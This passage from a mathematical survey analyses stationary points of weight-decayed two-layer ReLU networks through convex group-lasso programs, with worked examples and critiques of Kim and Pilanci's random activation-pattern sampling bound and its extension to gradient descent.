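The multipliers ζ_i for the inequalities can't be negative and must be zero wherever x_iᵀv is not zero. The multipliers ξ_i for the equalities may have either sign. A block that comes from a neuron satisfies every inequality strictly, so all its ζ_i are zero. Setting ξ_i = g_iλ_i then turns the condition into the equation for βû above. The same argument applies to a block with a negative output weight, with the signs of λ_i reversed.

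Each pattern also has an empty partner block with the opposite output sign. For an empty block, the KKT conditions require multipliers that give the corresponding vector a length of at most β. Choosing ξ_i = −g_iλ_i gives −βû, which has length β. So the blocks satisfy every condition, and because the problem is convex, they are a global optimum.

The converse is false, because ξ_i can be any number while g_iλ_i must lie between 0 and λ_i. In the three-point example, the lowest loss with only the pattern 1, 0, 0 available was 0.131, and the neuron that attains it has αu ≈ (0.859, −0.859). This neuron is on the boundary of the third example and is optimal for its own three-way pattern (on, off, zero). But slightly increasing its second coordinate shortens the weight vector and adds only a second-order error in the third prediction. The loss falls, so the point isn't stationary. Anyone who searches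 for bad stationary points by solving convex programs therefore has to check each candidate for stationarity. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) fixes the activation patterns, minimizes the loss under the constraints they imply, and then tests whether the minimizer is stationary, with an adjustable slope between 0 and 1 for each ReLU whose input is numerically zero.

### Why on/off patterns are not enough

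Ordinary patterns count a zero as on, so one might hope to use them in Theorem 3 as well. A case with two examples and one neuron shows that this fails. Let the inputs be (1, −1) and (0, 1), both with label 1, and let β = 0.1. Take the neuron u = (√0.9, 0), α = √0.9. Its outputs are 0.9 and 0, so the residuals are 0.1 and 1, and the second example is exactly on the kink. The condition for û = (1, 0) is

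(0.1, 0) = 0.1·(1, −1) + g·(0, 1),

which holds for g = 0.1. With only one example on the kink, every g between 0 and 1 belongs to the true Clarke subdifferential, so this network is Clarke stationary. Its loss is ½(0.01 + 1) + 0.09 = 0.595.

The first example is on, and the block is (a, b) with a ≥ b. The table gives the optimum of the convex program for each way of treating the second example.

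| Second example | Constraint | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| on | b ≥ 0 | 0.211 |
| off | b ≤ 0 | 0.568 |
| zero | b = 0 | 0.595 |

Only the three-way pattern gives the stationary point's loss. Both on/off patterns whose cones contain the neuron allow a lower loss. The point lies on a ridge, with lower loss on both sides, so it is neither a local minimum nor directionally stationary. It still meets the weaker Clarke condition, the one that the convergence theorem for stochastic subgradient methods guarantees.

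If no example is exactly on a kink, the three-way patterns contain no zeros and Theorem 3 holds with ordinary patterns. This is typical at a random start but not guaranteed after training, since Wu and colleagues observed neurons that became orthogonal to an input.

### From the loss gap to the missing patterns

Suppose the network is wide enough for p* to equal the optimum of the full program, so m ≥ m*. Then Theorem 3 gives an exact formula for the gap:

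L(θ) − p* = (optimum of the subsampled program) − (optimum of the full program).

The list of patterns at a stationary point therefore determines its loss, and adding patterns to the list can only lower the optimum. If the list contains every pattern that some optimal solution uses, the stationary point is a global optimum. In the three-point example, one nonzero neuron with the pattern on, off, on is enough. Any stationary network that contains one has loss 0.129, whatever its other neurons do. (Wang and colleagues also use the convex program to test a given network for global optimality and to study the valleys of the loss.)

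For fixed data and β there are only finitely many lists, so the loss takes only finitely many values at stationary points, even across all widths. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, make the related point that a stationary network's nonzero input weights can point in only finitely many directions, even though the network may have continuously many versions, for example through splitting. This follows from the projection formula for û, because each subsampled program has a unique vector of residuals.

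The all-zero network has the worst possible list of patterns. Its neurons are all at u = 0, so their three-way pattern is zero for every example. The cone for this pattern contains only vectors with Xv = 0. A nonzero block in this cone would add to the penalty without changing any output, so the block is zero at the optimum. The subsampled program then has the value ½‖y‖², which is 0.5 in the three-point example. The full program has the value 0.129, so the gap is 0.371 and the approximation factor is about 3.9. Theorem 3 is correct here, but it implies only that the all-zero network is the best network with no active neurons.

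This case depends on how the theorem treats zero neurons. If the on/off convention (x_iᵀu ≥ 0 counts as on) applied to them, their pattern would be 1, 1, 1. The program for that pattern has optimum 0.257, so the all-zero network would not solve it.

A zero neuron contributes no useful pattern because both stationarity equations reduce to 0 = 0 when u and α are zero, whatever the residuals are. But an empty block in the convex program must still satisfy the dual constraint on its cone, which for a positive output sign means that λᵀ(Xû)₊ can't exceed β for any unit vector û in the cone. In the network, a violation affects the loss near zero only at second order, as in the one-neuron example, so it doesn't affect the gradient there. In the three-point example, the direction û = (1, 0) gives λᵀ(Xû)₊ = 1 at the all-zero network, which is ten times β, so that network is a saddle.

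A local minimum must also pass this second-order test. This is consistent with Haeffele and Vidal's result, which Zeger and Pilanci recount, that a local minimum with a zero neuron is a global minimum. The result would apply to the all-zero network if that network were a local minimum, but it is not.

With a single neuron, the only stationary points in the three-point example are the all-zero network and the global optimum, which can be verified by checking all 13 three-way patterns. Gradient descent can reach either. If both coordinates of u start negative, which happens for a quarter of all random directions, the neuron is off for all three examples and, with a small step size, shrinks to zero as in the one-neuron example. The optimum has the pattern on, off, on, which covers only an eighth of all directions, so in most runs that find the optimum, the neuron must have entered this cone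 during training. Theorem 3 depends only on the final patterns and gives no way to predict them from the initial ones.

### Stationary points as group lasso solutions

*The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) describes the same structure in terms of sparse regression. Each matrix D_iX or −D_iX is one group of features in the group lasso, and a stationary point solves the same regression with most of the groups missing. The analysis also covers other activation functions made of two linear pieces, such as the absolute value and the leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

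Ergen and Pilanci's theorem is simpler than that of Wang and colleagues, since it uses m ordinary on/off patterns for a network of width m, but in this form it is too strong. They first prove the three-way version by the same comparison of conditions. They then consider an example marked zero and the two on/off patterns next to it, and claim that at least one of these patterns has its best direction on the shared boundary. They argue that if both best directions were off the boundary, a weighted average of the two would lie on it and produce a contradiction. But the two patterns have different objective functions, so no contradiction follows. In the two-example case above, the best directions are (1, 1)/√2 on one side and (1, −1)/√2 on the other, both strictly off the boundary, and the stationary neuron, which lies in only these two cones, is optimal in neither.

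Zero neurons cause a second problem. In the three-point example, only three of the six on/off patterns leave the optimum at 0.5, so no choice of m different patterns works for an all-zero network with m ≥ 4 neurons. The theorem holds if we count only the patterns of nonzero neurons and assume that none of these neurons has an example on its kink. Kim and Pilanci need this version because their approximation result compares subsampled and full programs with on/off patterns.

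Ergen and Pilanci also suggest viewing gradient descent as an active-set method for the group lasso. In this view, gradient descent works with a small set of groups at a time, and groups enter and leave the set as the neurons' activation patterns change. The analogy is useful, but a complete active-set solver also checks the groups it has left out before it stops, and adds any that would lower the objective. Gradient descent has no such check. It adds a new pattern only when a neuron crosses a boundary, so once all neurons have settled, it can't add a missing pattern, no matter how much that pattern would lower the loss.

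## How much is lost by keeping a random subset of patterns

A stationary point is optimal for the patterns its neurons have, so any gap between its objective value and p* comes from the missing patterns. Any practical network leaves out almost all patterns, since Gaussian data with n = d = 1,000 has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Kim and Pilanci's main theorem bounds the gap when the remaining patterns are a random sample. That theorem compares only convex programs, but they extend the bound to gradient methods in a separate theorem.

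### The theorem

A random pattern is the set of examples that satisfy x_iᵀg ≥ 0, where g is a vector with d independent standard Gaussian entries. A neuron with Gaussian starting weights has such a pattern. Kim and Pilanci draw m/2 patterns and solve the subsampled program, which has two blocks per pattern and therefore m potential neurons. Leaving out patterns removes options, so the optimum p̃ of this program can't be below the optimum of the full program, even though they call it a relaxation.

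Besides the Gaussian data and the constant ratio c = n/d ≥ 1 mentioned at the start, their Theorem 2.1 assumes that d is sufficiently large. The width has to be a constant of at least 1 times

max{m*, 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ)},

where δ is a small probability of failure. Then, with high probability over the data and the sampled patterns,

p* ≤ p̃ ≤ C√(log 2n) · p*,

where C depends only on c. The labels can be anything, even functions of the inputs.

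These two inequalities hold without the condition m ≥ m*. The subsampled solution has at most m nonzero blocks, so it is a network of width m, and p* ≤ p̃ at every width. The proof of the upper bound compares p̃ with a quantity that is below the loss of every network, however wide. So on the order of log n patterns are enough to come within the stated factor of the best loss at any width.

The constants are large, though. For n = d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term in the maximum is about 14,700, which means about 7,400 patterns, while an optimal solution of the full program needs at most 1,001. With c = 1 and the same δ, n exceeds this logarithmic term only above about 18,500 examples.

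### Dropping the cone constraints

The cone constraints make the subsampled program hard to analyze, so the proof first drops them. Without them, the two blocks v_i and w_i of a pattern matter only through their difference r_i = v_i − w_i, and the unconstrained program is

minimize ½‖Σ D_iXr_i − y‖² + β Σ‖r_i‖ over all vectors r_i.

This is a plain group lasso. *Randomized Geometric Algebra Methods for Convex Neural Networks* (2024) points out that it also describes a different kind of network, the gated ReLU network. In this network, a fixed vector g_i determines whether neuron i is on, and a separate vector r_i determines its output when it is on. The neuron can therefore output a negative value when it is on, or output zero when xᵀr_i is positive.

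Let q be the optimum of the unconstrained program with all patterns and q̃ its optimum with the sampled ones. Since ‖v_i − w_i‖ ≤ ‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖, dropping the cones never raises the optimum, and neither does adding patterns. So for a network wide enough to reach the full program's optimum,

q ≤ p* ≤ p̃ and q ≤ q̃ ≤ p̃.

Either q̃ or p* can be larger. Both cases occur in the earlier example with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), labels 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1.

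| Available patterns | Optimum with cones | Optimum without cones |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 0.129 | 0.095 |
| only 1, 0, 0 | 0.131 | 0.095 |
| only 1, 1, 1 | 0.257 | 0.237 |

The value 0.095 comes from the vector r = (0.9, 0) with the pattern 1, 0, 0, which together output 0.9 on the first example and 0 on the others. A ReLU neuron with this weight vector would also output 0.9 on the third example, where xᵀr = 0.9, but the gate sets that output to 0.

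The rest of the proof bounds q̃ from above and q from below, shows that the two bounds differ by a constant factor, and then puts the cones back.

### Fitting the labels with the sampled patterns

For a symmetric matrix A, let λmin(A) and λmax(A) be its smallest and largest eigenvalues, which are the extreme values of vᵀAv over unit vectors v. The matrix that decides how well random patterns can fit labels is the average

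M = E[DXXᵀD],

where D is a random pattern. Let M̃ be the corresponding average over N sampled patterns D₁, …, D_N. If M̃ is invertible, set

r_i = (1/N) XᵀD_iM̃⁻¹y.

The predictions then sum to Σ D_iXr_i = M̃M̃⁻¹y = y, so the fit is exact. The squared lengths of the r_i sum to yᵀM̃⁻¹y/N, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lengths sum to at most √(yᵀM̃⁻¹y). This gives q̃ ≤ β√(yᵀM̃⁻¹y), which Kim and Pilanci derive with a longer argument that uses ridge regression.

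M̃ still has to be close enough to M. The matrix Chernoff inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent random matrices without negative eigenvalues has eigenvalues far from those of its expectation. Here it shows that λmin(M̃) is at least half of λmin(M), with probability at least 1 − δ, once

N ≥ 8κ log(n/δ), with κ = λmax(XXᵀ)/λmin(M).

Therefore q̃ ≤ √2·β‖y‖/√λmin(M). The logarithm in the number of patterns comes from this step, because the inequality must bound n eigenvalues at once. It is unrelated to the √(log 2n) in the approximation factor.

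Without weight decay, 2κ log(n/δ) random patterns can fit any labels exactly, by a similar argument. Each pattern contributes d adjustable numbers, so no method can do this with fewer than n/d patterns. When κ is a constant multiple of n/d, random sampling is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

How much is lost depends on the form of the penalty. Kim and Pilanci also analyze the unconstrained program with a penalty on the squared lengths ‖r_i‖², and its optimum falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of patterns N grows. Dividing one vector equally among N similar patterns cuts the sum of squares by a factor of N, so a small sample would be far worse than the full set. The group lasso instead penalizes the sum of lengths, which this division leaves unchanged, so using more patterns does not lower the penalty in the same way.

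### A lower bound from the labels

To bound q from below, we need a dual certificate. Without cones, the dual constraint requires ‖XᵀD_iλ‖ ≤ β for every pattern. Kim and Pilanci try λ = ky, a multiple of the labels, with k as large as the constraint allows:

k = β / max_i‖XᵀD_iy‖.

The dual objective −½‖λ‖² + λᵀy then equals k‖y‖²(1 − k/2). Since ‖XᵀD_iy‖ is at most √λmax(XXᵀ)·‖y‖ for every pattern,

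p* ≥ q ≥ G·β‖y‖/√λmax(XXᵀ), with G = 1 − k/2.

In the three-point example, this choice gives λ = (0.1, 0, 0) and the value 0.095, so the bound k‖y‖²(1 − k/2) equals q.

The explicit version of the theorem, the paper's Theorem D.1, needs G ≥ ½, although the printed statement has the inequality reversed. This condition does not limit the result. It holds if k ≤ 1. If k > 1, the vector y satisfies the dual constraint, and its dual value is ½‖y‖². This is also the loss of the all-zero network, so weight decay is strong enough that p* and p̃ both equal ½‖y‖², and nothing is lost by sampling.

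With G ≥ ½, dividing the upper bound on q̃ by the lower bound on q gives q̃ ≤ 2√(2κ)·q, which leaves only κ to bound.

### Why Gaussian data keep κ small

For a Gaussian matrix, λmax(XXᵀ) is at most 2(√n + √d)² with high probability, which is 2(√c + 1)²d.

The entry M_ij is x_iᵀx_j times the probability that a random neuron is on for both examples. This probability is ½ − θ_ij/2π, where θ_ij is the angle between the two inputs, so it is ½ on the diagonal. Two different Gaussian inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so off the diagonal it is close to ¼. Since ‖x_i‖² is close to d, M is approximately ¼XXᵀ + (d/4)I, and λmin(M) should be at least about d/4. Kim and Pilanci prove that λmin(M) ≥ d/10, using a theorem of El Karoui on matrices whose entries are smooth functions of x_iᵀx_j/d. The function here has infinite slope at angle zero, so they replace it with a straight line near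 that point and treat the diagonal separately.

Together, the two estimates give κ ≤ 20(√c + 1)². So with at least 160(√c + 1)² log(n/δ) random patterns, the unconstrained optimum is at most a constant times its value with all patterns. For c = 1, the constant is about 25.

In this step, "d sufficiently large" is a severe requirement. The proof requires every ‖x_i‖² to be within a fraction 1/(100c·log 2n) of d. For n Gaussian vectors with n = d, the squared norms are that close to d only when d is in the hundreds of millions. The inequality itself probably holds for much smaller d, since d/10 is well below the limiting value of d/4.

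A different argument supports this. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, bound eigenvalues of related matrices by expanding them in powers of the cosines between inputs. If t is the cosine of θ_ij, then

M_ij = ‖x_i‖‖x_j‖ · (t/4 + t·arcsin(t)/2π), where t·arcsin(t) = t² + t⁴/6 + 3t⁶/40 + …

All coefficients are positive, and raising every entry of the cosine matrix to the same power gives a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so we can drop any of these terms and still have a valid lower bound. If we keep only t⁴ and higher powers, they contribute about 0.091 on the diagonal, where t = 1, and almost nothing elsewhere, because a typical t is about 0.03 when n = d = 1,000. The eigenvalues are therefore close to 0.09 before we multiply by the squared lengths, the smallest of which is about 0.86d. This makes λmin(M) at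 least roughly 0.07d, so the bound changes only slightly.

### Putting the cones back

A solution of the unconstrained program is not yet a ReLU network, because r_i can lie outside the cone C_i. But r_i can still be written as v_i − w_i with both vectors inside the cone. The two resulting neurons, one with a positive and one with a negative output weight, give the same outputs as r_i. The cost is that ‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖ can exceed ‖r_i‖. Kim and Pilanci define the cone sharpness for a unit vector z as

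S(C, z) = min{‖v‖ + ‖w‖ : v, w ∈ C and v − w = z}.

If the sharpness is at most S for every sampled cone and every direction, then p̃ ≤ S·q̃. The squared error stays the same, and the penalty grows by at most a factor of S.

In the plane, the largest sharpness of a cone with opening angle φ is 1/sin(φ/2). The cone for the pattern 1, 0, 0 in the three-point example has an opening angle of 45°, so its largest sharpness is about 2.6. The sharpness for the direction (1, 0) is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. Replacing the vector (0.9, 0) with v = (0.9, −0.9) and w = (0, −0.9) raises the loss from 0.095 to 0.222. The best network with this pattern has loss 0.131, so this way of returning to the cones can increase the loss much more than necessary.

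The loss is large when cones are narrow. If 300 lines through the origin divide the plane evenly, each cone opens by 0.6° and its largest sharpness is about 190. No bound holds for all cones, so the theorem depends on random cones being reasonably wide when the dimension grows in proportion to the number of examples.

A cone is wide enough if some vector lies far enough inside it. Suppose a vector u of length at most 1 satisfies the cone's inequality for each example k by a margin of at least ε|x_kᵀz|. Then u + εz and u − εz both lie in the cone. Dividing them by 2ε gives two vectors whose difference is z and whose lengths add up to at most 1 + 1/ε, so the sharpness is at most 1 + 1/ε.

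The proof takes as its center the Gaussian vector g that produced the pattern, plus a correction that raises the small margins. Gaussian data have the same distribution after any rotation, so we can rotate the coordinates until g points along the first axis. The margin of example k along this axis is then b_k, the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, and the other coordinates of the data remain Gaussian and independent of the margins. Most margins are of order 1, but the smallest of the n is only about 1/n, so g alone would give a sharpness of order n. The correction lies in the other d − 1 coordinates and is chosen separately for each z.

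### Where the logarithm comes from

To show that a short correction exists for every z, Kim and Pilanci take the dual of the problem of finding one. They then have to show that a vector ν with nonnegative entries and bᵀν ≤ 1 can't be long unless ‖Xᵀν‖ is greater than 1. Gordon's comparison theorem replaces a minimum over one set and maximum over another, for a Gaussian matrix, by a simpler problem with two independent Gaussian vectors. In this case, it replaces the smallest possible ‖Xᵀν‖ among vectors ν of a given length by the smallest value of

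‖ν‖·‖h‖ + ξᵀν,

where h has about d standard Gaussian entries and ξ has n. The first term is close to ‖ν‖√d. The second can be negative if ν puts its weight on examples where ξ is negative, so the proof has to limit the damage.

It splits the examples into two groups. For the d examples with the smallest margins, the constraint bᵀν ≤ 1 hardly restricts ν. But the negative entries of ξ on these examples form a vector of length about √(d/2), which is less than √d, so the first term outweighs them. The remaining examples have margins of at least 1/(2c), so the constraint limits the total weight on them to 2c. There the proof uses the fact that none of the n entries of ξ is likely to be below −10√(log 2n). The damage is then at most 20c√(log 2n), and this is the step that creates the logarithm. The result is that for every z the sharpness is at most

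2 + 200c√(c log 2n).

Kim and Pilanci name the removal of the logarithm as an important open problem, and there seems to be no published version for ReLU networks without it. But a small change in their own argument appears to be enough. For any number τ ≥ 0, the constraint bᵀν ≤ 1 gives

ξᵀν ≥ (ξ + τb)ᵀν − τ ≥ −‖ν‖·‖(ξ + τb)₋‖ − τ,

where the subscript keeps only the negative entries. They choose τ = 20c√(log 2n), which is large enough to leave no negative entries outside the first group. Only the length of the negative part matters, however, and a few very negative entries barely affect it. Its expected square is at most 2n/(3πτ). With the constant choice τ = c this is about 0.21d, so the length is about 0.46√d, with only small fluctuations around that value.

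The expression from Gordon's theorem is then at least about 0.54√d·‖ν‖ − c, which exceeds 1 once ‖ν‖ reaches 2(1 + c)/√d. The rest of the proof is unchanged and, for large d, bounds the sharpness by about 2 + 4√c(1 + c), which is a constant. For c = 1 this bound is about 10, whereas the published formula gives 553 at a thousand examples. If this calculation is right, keeping a random sample of patterns loses only a constant factor.

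### The size of the bound

Multiplying the pieces, Theorem D.1 states that p̃ is at most

2√20(√c + 1)(2 + 200c√(c log 2n))

times p*. (The proof's own estimates give √40 in place of √20. The smaller constant is correct up to a vanishing error, because λmax(XXᵀ) is close to (√n + √d)² and not to twice that.)

Kim and Pilanci don't put numbers into this formula. For n = d = 1,000, it gives 17.9 × 553, or about 9,900. With labels of ±1 (so ‖y‖² = n) and β = 1, the all-zero network has loss 500 and the lower bound on p* is about √1000/√4000 = 0.5, so this network's loss is within a factor of about 1,000 of p*. The subsampled program can always choose the all-zero network, so p̃ is within the same factor of p*, and the theorem's weaker bound adds nothing at this size.

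The comparison changes as n grows, because the loss of the all-zero network grows in proportion to n while the bound barely changes. The proof also gives an absolute limit on p̃, which equals the sharpness bound times √2·β‖y‖/√λmin(M). The next table uses n = d, labels of ±1, β = 1 and the estimate λmin(M) ≥ d/10.

| n = d | Factor in Theorem D.1 | Largest p̃ the proof allows | Loss of the all-zero network |
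|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 11,300 | 2,800 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 3,100 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,700 | 3,400 | 500,000 |

With about 5,500 or more examples, the bound guarantees that the subsampled optimum has a lower loss than the all-zero network. With a million, it guarantees a loss below one percent of the all-zero network's, even for random labels. Weaker weight decay also helps, because the third column is proportional to β. With β = 0.01 and a thousand examples, the loss is at most 25, compared with 500 for the all-zero network.

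With the constant sharpness bound of 10, the factor for n = d would be about 180 at every size, and the largest allowed p̃ would be about 45β. That would already be informative at a thousand examples with β = 1, if d = 1,000 is large enough for the estimates to hold.

### The algorithm and what happens in practice

As in the full program, a solution of the subsampled program converts directly into a network with the same loss. This gives the randomized algorithm in Theorem 2.3 of Kim and Pilanci, which comes within a factor of order √log n of p* in time of order d³m³. The subsampled program has about dm variables, and an interior-point solver takes time cubic in that number. The rank of the data no longer appears in the exponent, where it made the full program intractable at constant n/d. The approximation does not require m ≥ m*, so m can be of order log n, which makes the time of order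 d³(log n)³.

The computation is still heavy with the theorem's constants. For n = d = 1,000 and 7,400 patterns, the program has nearly 15 million variables, and the cube of that number is about 3 × 10²¹.

Far fewer patterns seem to be enough in practice. In an experiment with n = 300 and d = 10, Kim and Pilanci solved the subsampled program with different numbers of patterns and strengths of weight decay. They report that about 30 neurons optimize the objective well, although they estimate that the full program has 30¹⁰ variables. With c = n/d = 30 and δ = 0.01, the theorem would require about 69,000 patterns and guarantee only a factor of about 4.8 million. The experiment is encouraging, but it can't measure the distance to p* because the full program is too large to solve. It can show that adding more random patterns stops helping, but this would also happen if the useful patterns were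 too rare to be sampled.

Some later users of the method assume that sampling loses nothing. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) states that the subsampled program keeps the same optimum under mild conditions, and credits Mishkin and colleagues. The optimum stays the same only if the sample contains all the patterns of at least one optimal solution. In the three-point example, a random pattern is the optimal one with probability 1/8, so 30 draws miss it less than 2% of the time. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a few thousand draws will almost certainly miss any given one, so the condition is mild only for data of low rank or problems with many different optimal solutions. For high-dimensional random data, an approximation bound is the most we can expect from sampling.

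Another option is to restrict the weights so that fewer patterns exist. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that the weights are sparse (mostly zero) and notes that this makes exact convex optimization possible on large data sets. For example, if each neuron uses at most two of 1,000 inputs, 1,000 examples allow at most about a billion patterns, which is still many but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

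### Data that are not Gaussian

The upper bound on q̃ and the lower bound on q hold for any inputs for which M is invertible. The proof uses the Gaussian assumption only for the size of κ and the sharpness of the cones.

A much weaker assumption is enough to bound λmin(M) from below. Becchetti and colleagues report a 2026 result by Song for unit-length inputs whose pairwise angles all lie between θ and π − θ. For such inputs, M equals the part of the ReLU neural tangent kernel that belongs to the hidden weights, and Song shows that its smallest eigenvalue is at least of order θ/√log n. No better bound is possible for the worst such data. So M is invertible whenever no two inputs are parallel or opposite, and the bound doesn't depend on the dimension.

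The numerator of κ, λmax(XXᵀ), can be large for real data. Suppose the inputs have unit length and an average inner product of ρ > 0, as is typical of images, whose pixel values are never negative. Then λmax(XXᵀ) is at least ρn, while λmin(M) can't exceed M's smallest diagonal entry, ½. So κ is at least 2ρn, and the theorem's pattern count, 8κ log(n/δ), grows faster than n. The bound on q̃/q grows at least as fast as √n. Subtracting the mean from the data would remove this particular cause of a large κ.

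Cone sharpness is the hardest part to extend beyond Gaussian data, because the proof uses the data's rotational symmetry and Gordon's theorem, which is about Gaussian matrices. Kim and Pilanci expect the result to hold for other rotationally symmetric distributions with suitable tails, but don't prove it. The cones can be narrow even when the inputs are well separated. For example, 300 evenly spread lines in the plane are as well separated as possible, but the sharpness is still about 190.

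The closest later sampling theorem avoids the cones by changing the activation function. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) studies threshold neurons, which output 1 when on and 0 otherwise, and spiking neurons, which apply such a threshold repeatedly over time. A threshold neuron's output on the training set is the pattern itself, so any sampled pattern with any coefficient is a valid neuron, without a cone constraint. The theorem bounds the total weight needed to fit the labels exactly with sampled patterns, relative to the total weight needed with all patterns. It requires only that the average of aaᵀ over random patterns a, an n × n matrix that plays the role of M, be invertible. The inputs need not be Gaussian.

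Sampling loses more for threshold networks than for ReLU networks. On Gaussian inputs of dimension d = 20, with 16n sampled patterns for a two-layer threshold network, the measured ratio was 10.4 for n = 200 examples, 15.3 for 400 and 19.1 for 600, growing roughly in proportion to √n. The theoretical factor grew at the same rate. Each threshold pattern contributes only one adjustable number, so fitting n arbitrary labels takes at least n patterns. Because a ReLU pattern contributes d adjustable numbers, a few patterns provide enough to fit all n labels when d is proportional to n. These experiments kept d at 20, so they do not test whether the ratio would also grow for ReLU networks with n/d constant.

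## Does gradient descent inherit the bound?

The sampling bound applies to convex programs whose patterns are drawn at random and then held fixed. Gradient descent also starts from random patterns, one per neuron, but they can change during training. Kim and Pilanci extend the bound to gradient descent in Theorem 2.5 by assuming that most of the patterns stay the same.

### The argument

Training starts from random weights, so each of the m neurons starts with a random pattern. Assumption A2 says that only a randomly chosen portion of these patterns, less than half, changes before the method converges. The method then reaches a stationary point θ, which solves the subsampled program for its final patterns. At least m/2 of those patterns are unchanged from the start. Let p′ be the optimum of the program with only these m/2 patterns. They are still a random sample, so the sampling theorem bounds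 p′. The program for all the final patterns has more options, so its optimum is at most p′. Together,

L(θ) ≤ p′ ≤ C√(log 2n) · p*.

The other conditions, including Gaussian data and the required width, are those of the sampling theorem.

This argument doesn't track the iterates, so it covers gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent, Adam (a popular variant with adaptive step sizes) and any other method that satisfies A2, whether or not the network is in the lazy regime. However, the theorem assumes convergence and gives no bound on how long it takes. The convergence theorem of Davis and colleagues gives no rate either.

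Because the proof uses ordinary on/off patterns, it also needs every nonzero neuron to end off its kinks.

### How far a neuron may turn

A neuron's pattern stays the same only if none of the n examples switches sides. Suppose its weight vector turns by an angle φ in a direction unrelated to the inputs. Each Gaussian input then switches with probability φ/π, independently of the others, so the whole pattern is unchanged with probability (1 − φ/π)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this falls to one half at φ ≈ 0.12°. A neuron that turns by 1° keeps more than 99% of its on/off states but has less than a 1% chance of keeping its whole pattern. Training moves neurons in directions that do depend on the inputs, so these numbers only give a sense of scale. Still, keeping most on/off states the same is far from enough to satisfy A2.

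The proof compares only the first and last patterns, so it still holds if the pattern changes temporarily. *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (2022) gives an example with four inputs in three dimensions. Gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, soon switches one input off and later back on.

The sampling theorem depends on the word "randomly" in A2. Any given example is on in about half of the initial patterns, often slightly fewer. If training changed exactly those patterns, fewer than half would have changed, but no surviving pattern could produce an output on that example, and the eigenvalue bound behind the theorem would fail. Some kinds of selection are harmless, such as selection by output weight, because a neuron with a small output weight turns slowly whatever its pattern is. But the gradient also depends on the pattern and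 the labels, and Kim and Pilanci do not show that the selection is close enough to random.

If the initial activation patterns are poor, keeping them can leave the loss high. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020) studies networks with one-dimensional inputs and biases that start at zero, so each neuron is initially active on either all the positive inputs or all the negative ones. The paper analyzes training through a modified loss that freezes these patterns and agrees with the true loss near initialization. With frozen patterns, the network is one straight line on the positive inputs and another on the negative ones, however many neurons it has. For a large class of data distributions, gradient descent never moves the biases far enough to change this shape.

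For example, take the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 0, 1 and 0. The best straight line is the constant 1/3, which leaves a squared-error term of 1/3. A wide enough network with other patterns can fit all three labels, so p* goes to zero as β does, and the approximation factor is unbounded. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2.5, which assumes Gaussian data. In high dimensions, Gaussian data give each neuron a different pattern, which is why the theorem needs that assumption as well as A2.

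### The evidence that patterns persist

Kim and Pilanci support A2 with a lemma and an experiment. The lemma comes from Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, who studied classification with a wide two-layer ReLU network when the data come from a mixture of well-separated distributions. In Kim and Pilanci's version of this "coupling lemma", the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 1/√m, and the data come from ℓ distributions. For every τ > 0, with high probability, at least a fraction

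1 − eτℓ/σ

of the patterns is unchanged after a number of steps t of order τ/η, up to logarithmic factors, where η is the step size.

The formula comes from a limit on how far each neuron can move. Cross-entropy, the classification loss that Li and Liang use, has a bounded derivative with respect to each output, so after t steps a neuron has moved at most about ηt. It can switch on or off for an input only if it started within that distance of the input's hyperplane. For a Gaussian weight vector, the chance of starting within τ of one hyperplane is at most about 0.8τ/σ, and for ℓ tight clusters of inputs the bound is ℓ times as large. The derivative of squared error has no such bound, because the residual can be arbitrarily large.

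The lemma therefore covers only a limited training time, which is very short for Gaussian data. Gaussian inputs do not form tight clusters, so each example counts as its own distribution and ℓ = n. To keep half the patterns, we then need τ ≤ σ/(2en). With n = 1,000 and m = 14,700, this allows about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶/η steps. Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηβ at every step, so it takes about 1/(ηβ) steps to have a substantial effect. For β = 1, that is more than half a million times as long as the lemma covers, ignoring its logarithmic factors. A2 is about the whole training run, and the lemma covers only its start.

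Using the squared loss, Kim and Pilanci count how many patterns change during gradient descent, once on random data and once on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They report that A2 holds in both cases. Neither the figure's caption nor the text that introduces it gives the number of examples, the width, the step size, the strength of weight decay or the length of the run. These settings matter because, with 50 examples, a neuron can turn by about 2.5° in an unrelated direction and still have an even chance of keeping its pattern. Also, if the run is short compared with 1/(ηβ) steps, weight decay has hardly begun to act. So the experiment shows that patterns can persist during gradient descent, but not that they persist until L reaches a stationary point.

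The scale of the starting weights matters too. Larger starting weights favor A2 because a given movement turns a long weight vector less than a short one. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (2024) analyzes how neurons with small starting weights turn toward a few directions early in training. The paper also gives a simple data set on which overparametrized networks trained from small starting weights converge only to a spurious stationary point.

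Gradient descent can also reach the global optimum when A2 fails, so A2 is at best a sufficient condition. The five neurons that Wang and colleagues trained on the three-point example all ended at zero or with the pattern 1, 0, 1, whose cone covers an eighth of all directions. If the five starting directions are independent and uniform, at least three neurons start in that cone only about 1.6% of the time. In nearly all such runs, more than half of the neurons would therefore have to change their pattern or go to zero, yet the network would still reach the global optimum.

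### Neurons that weight decay removes

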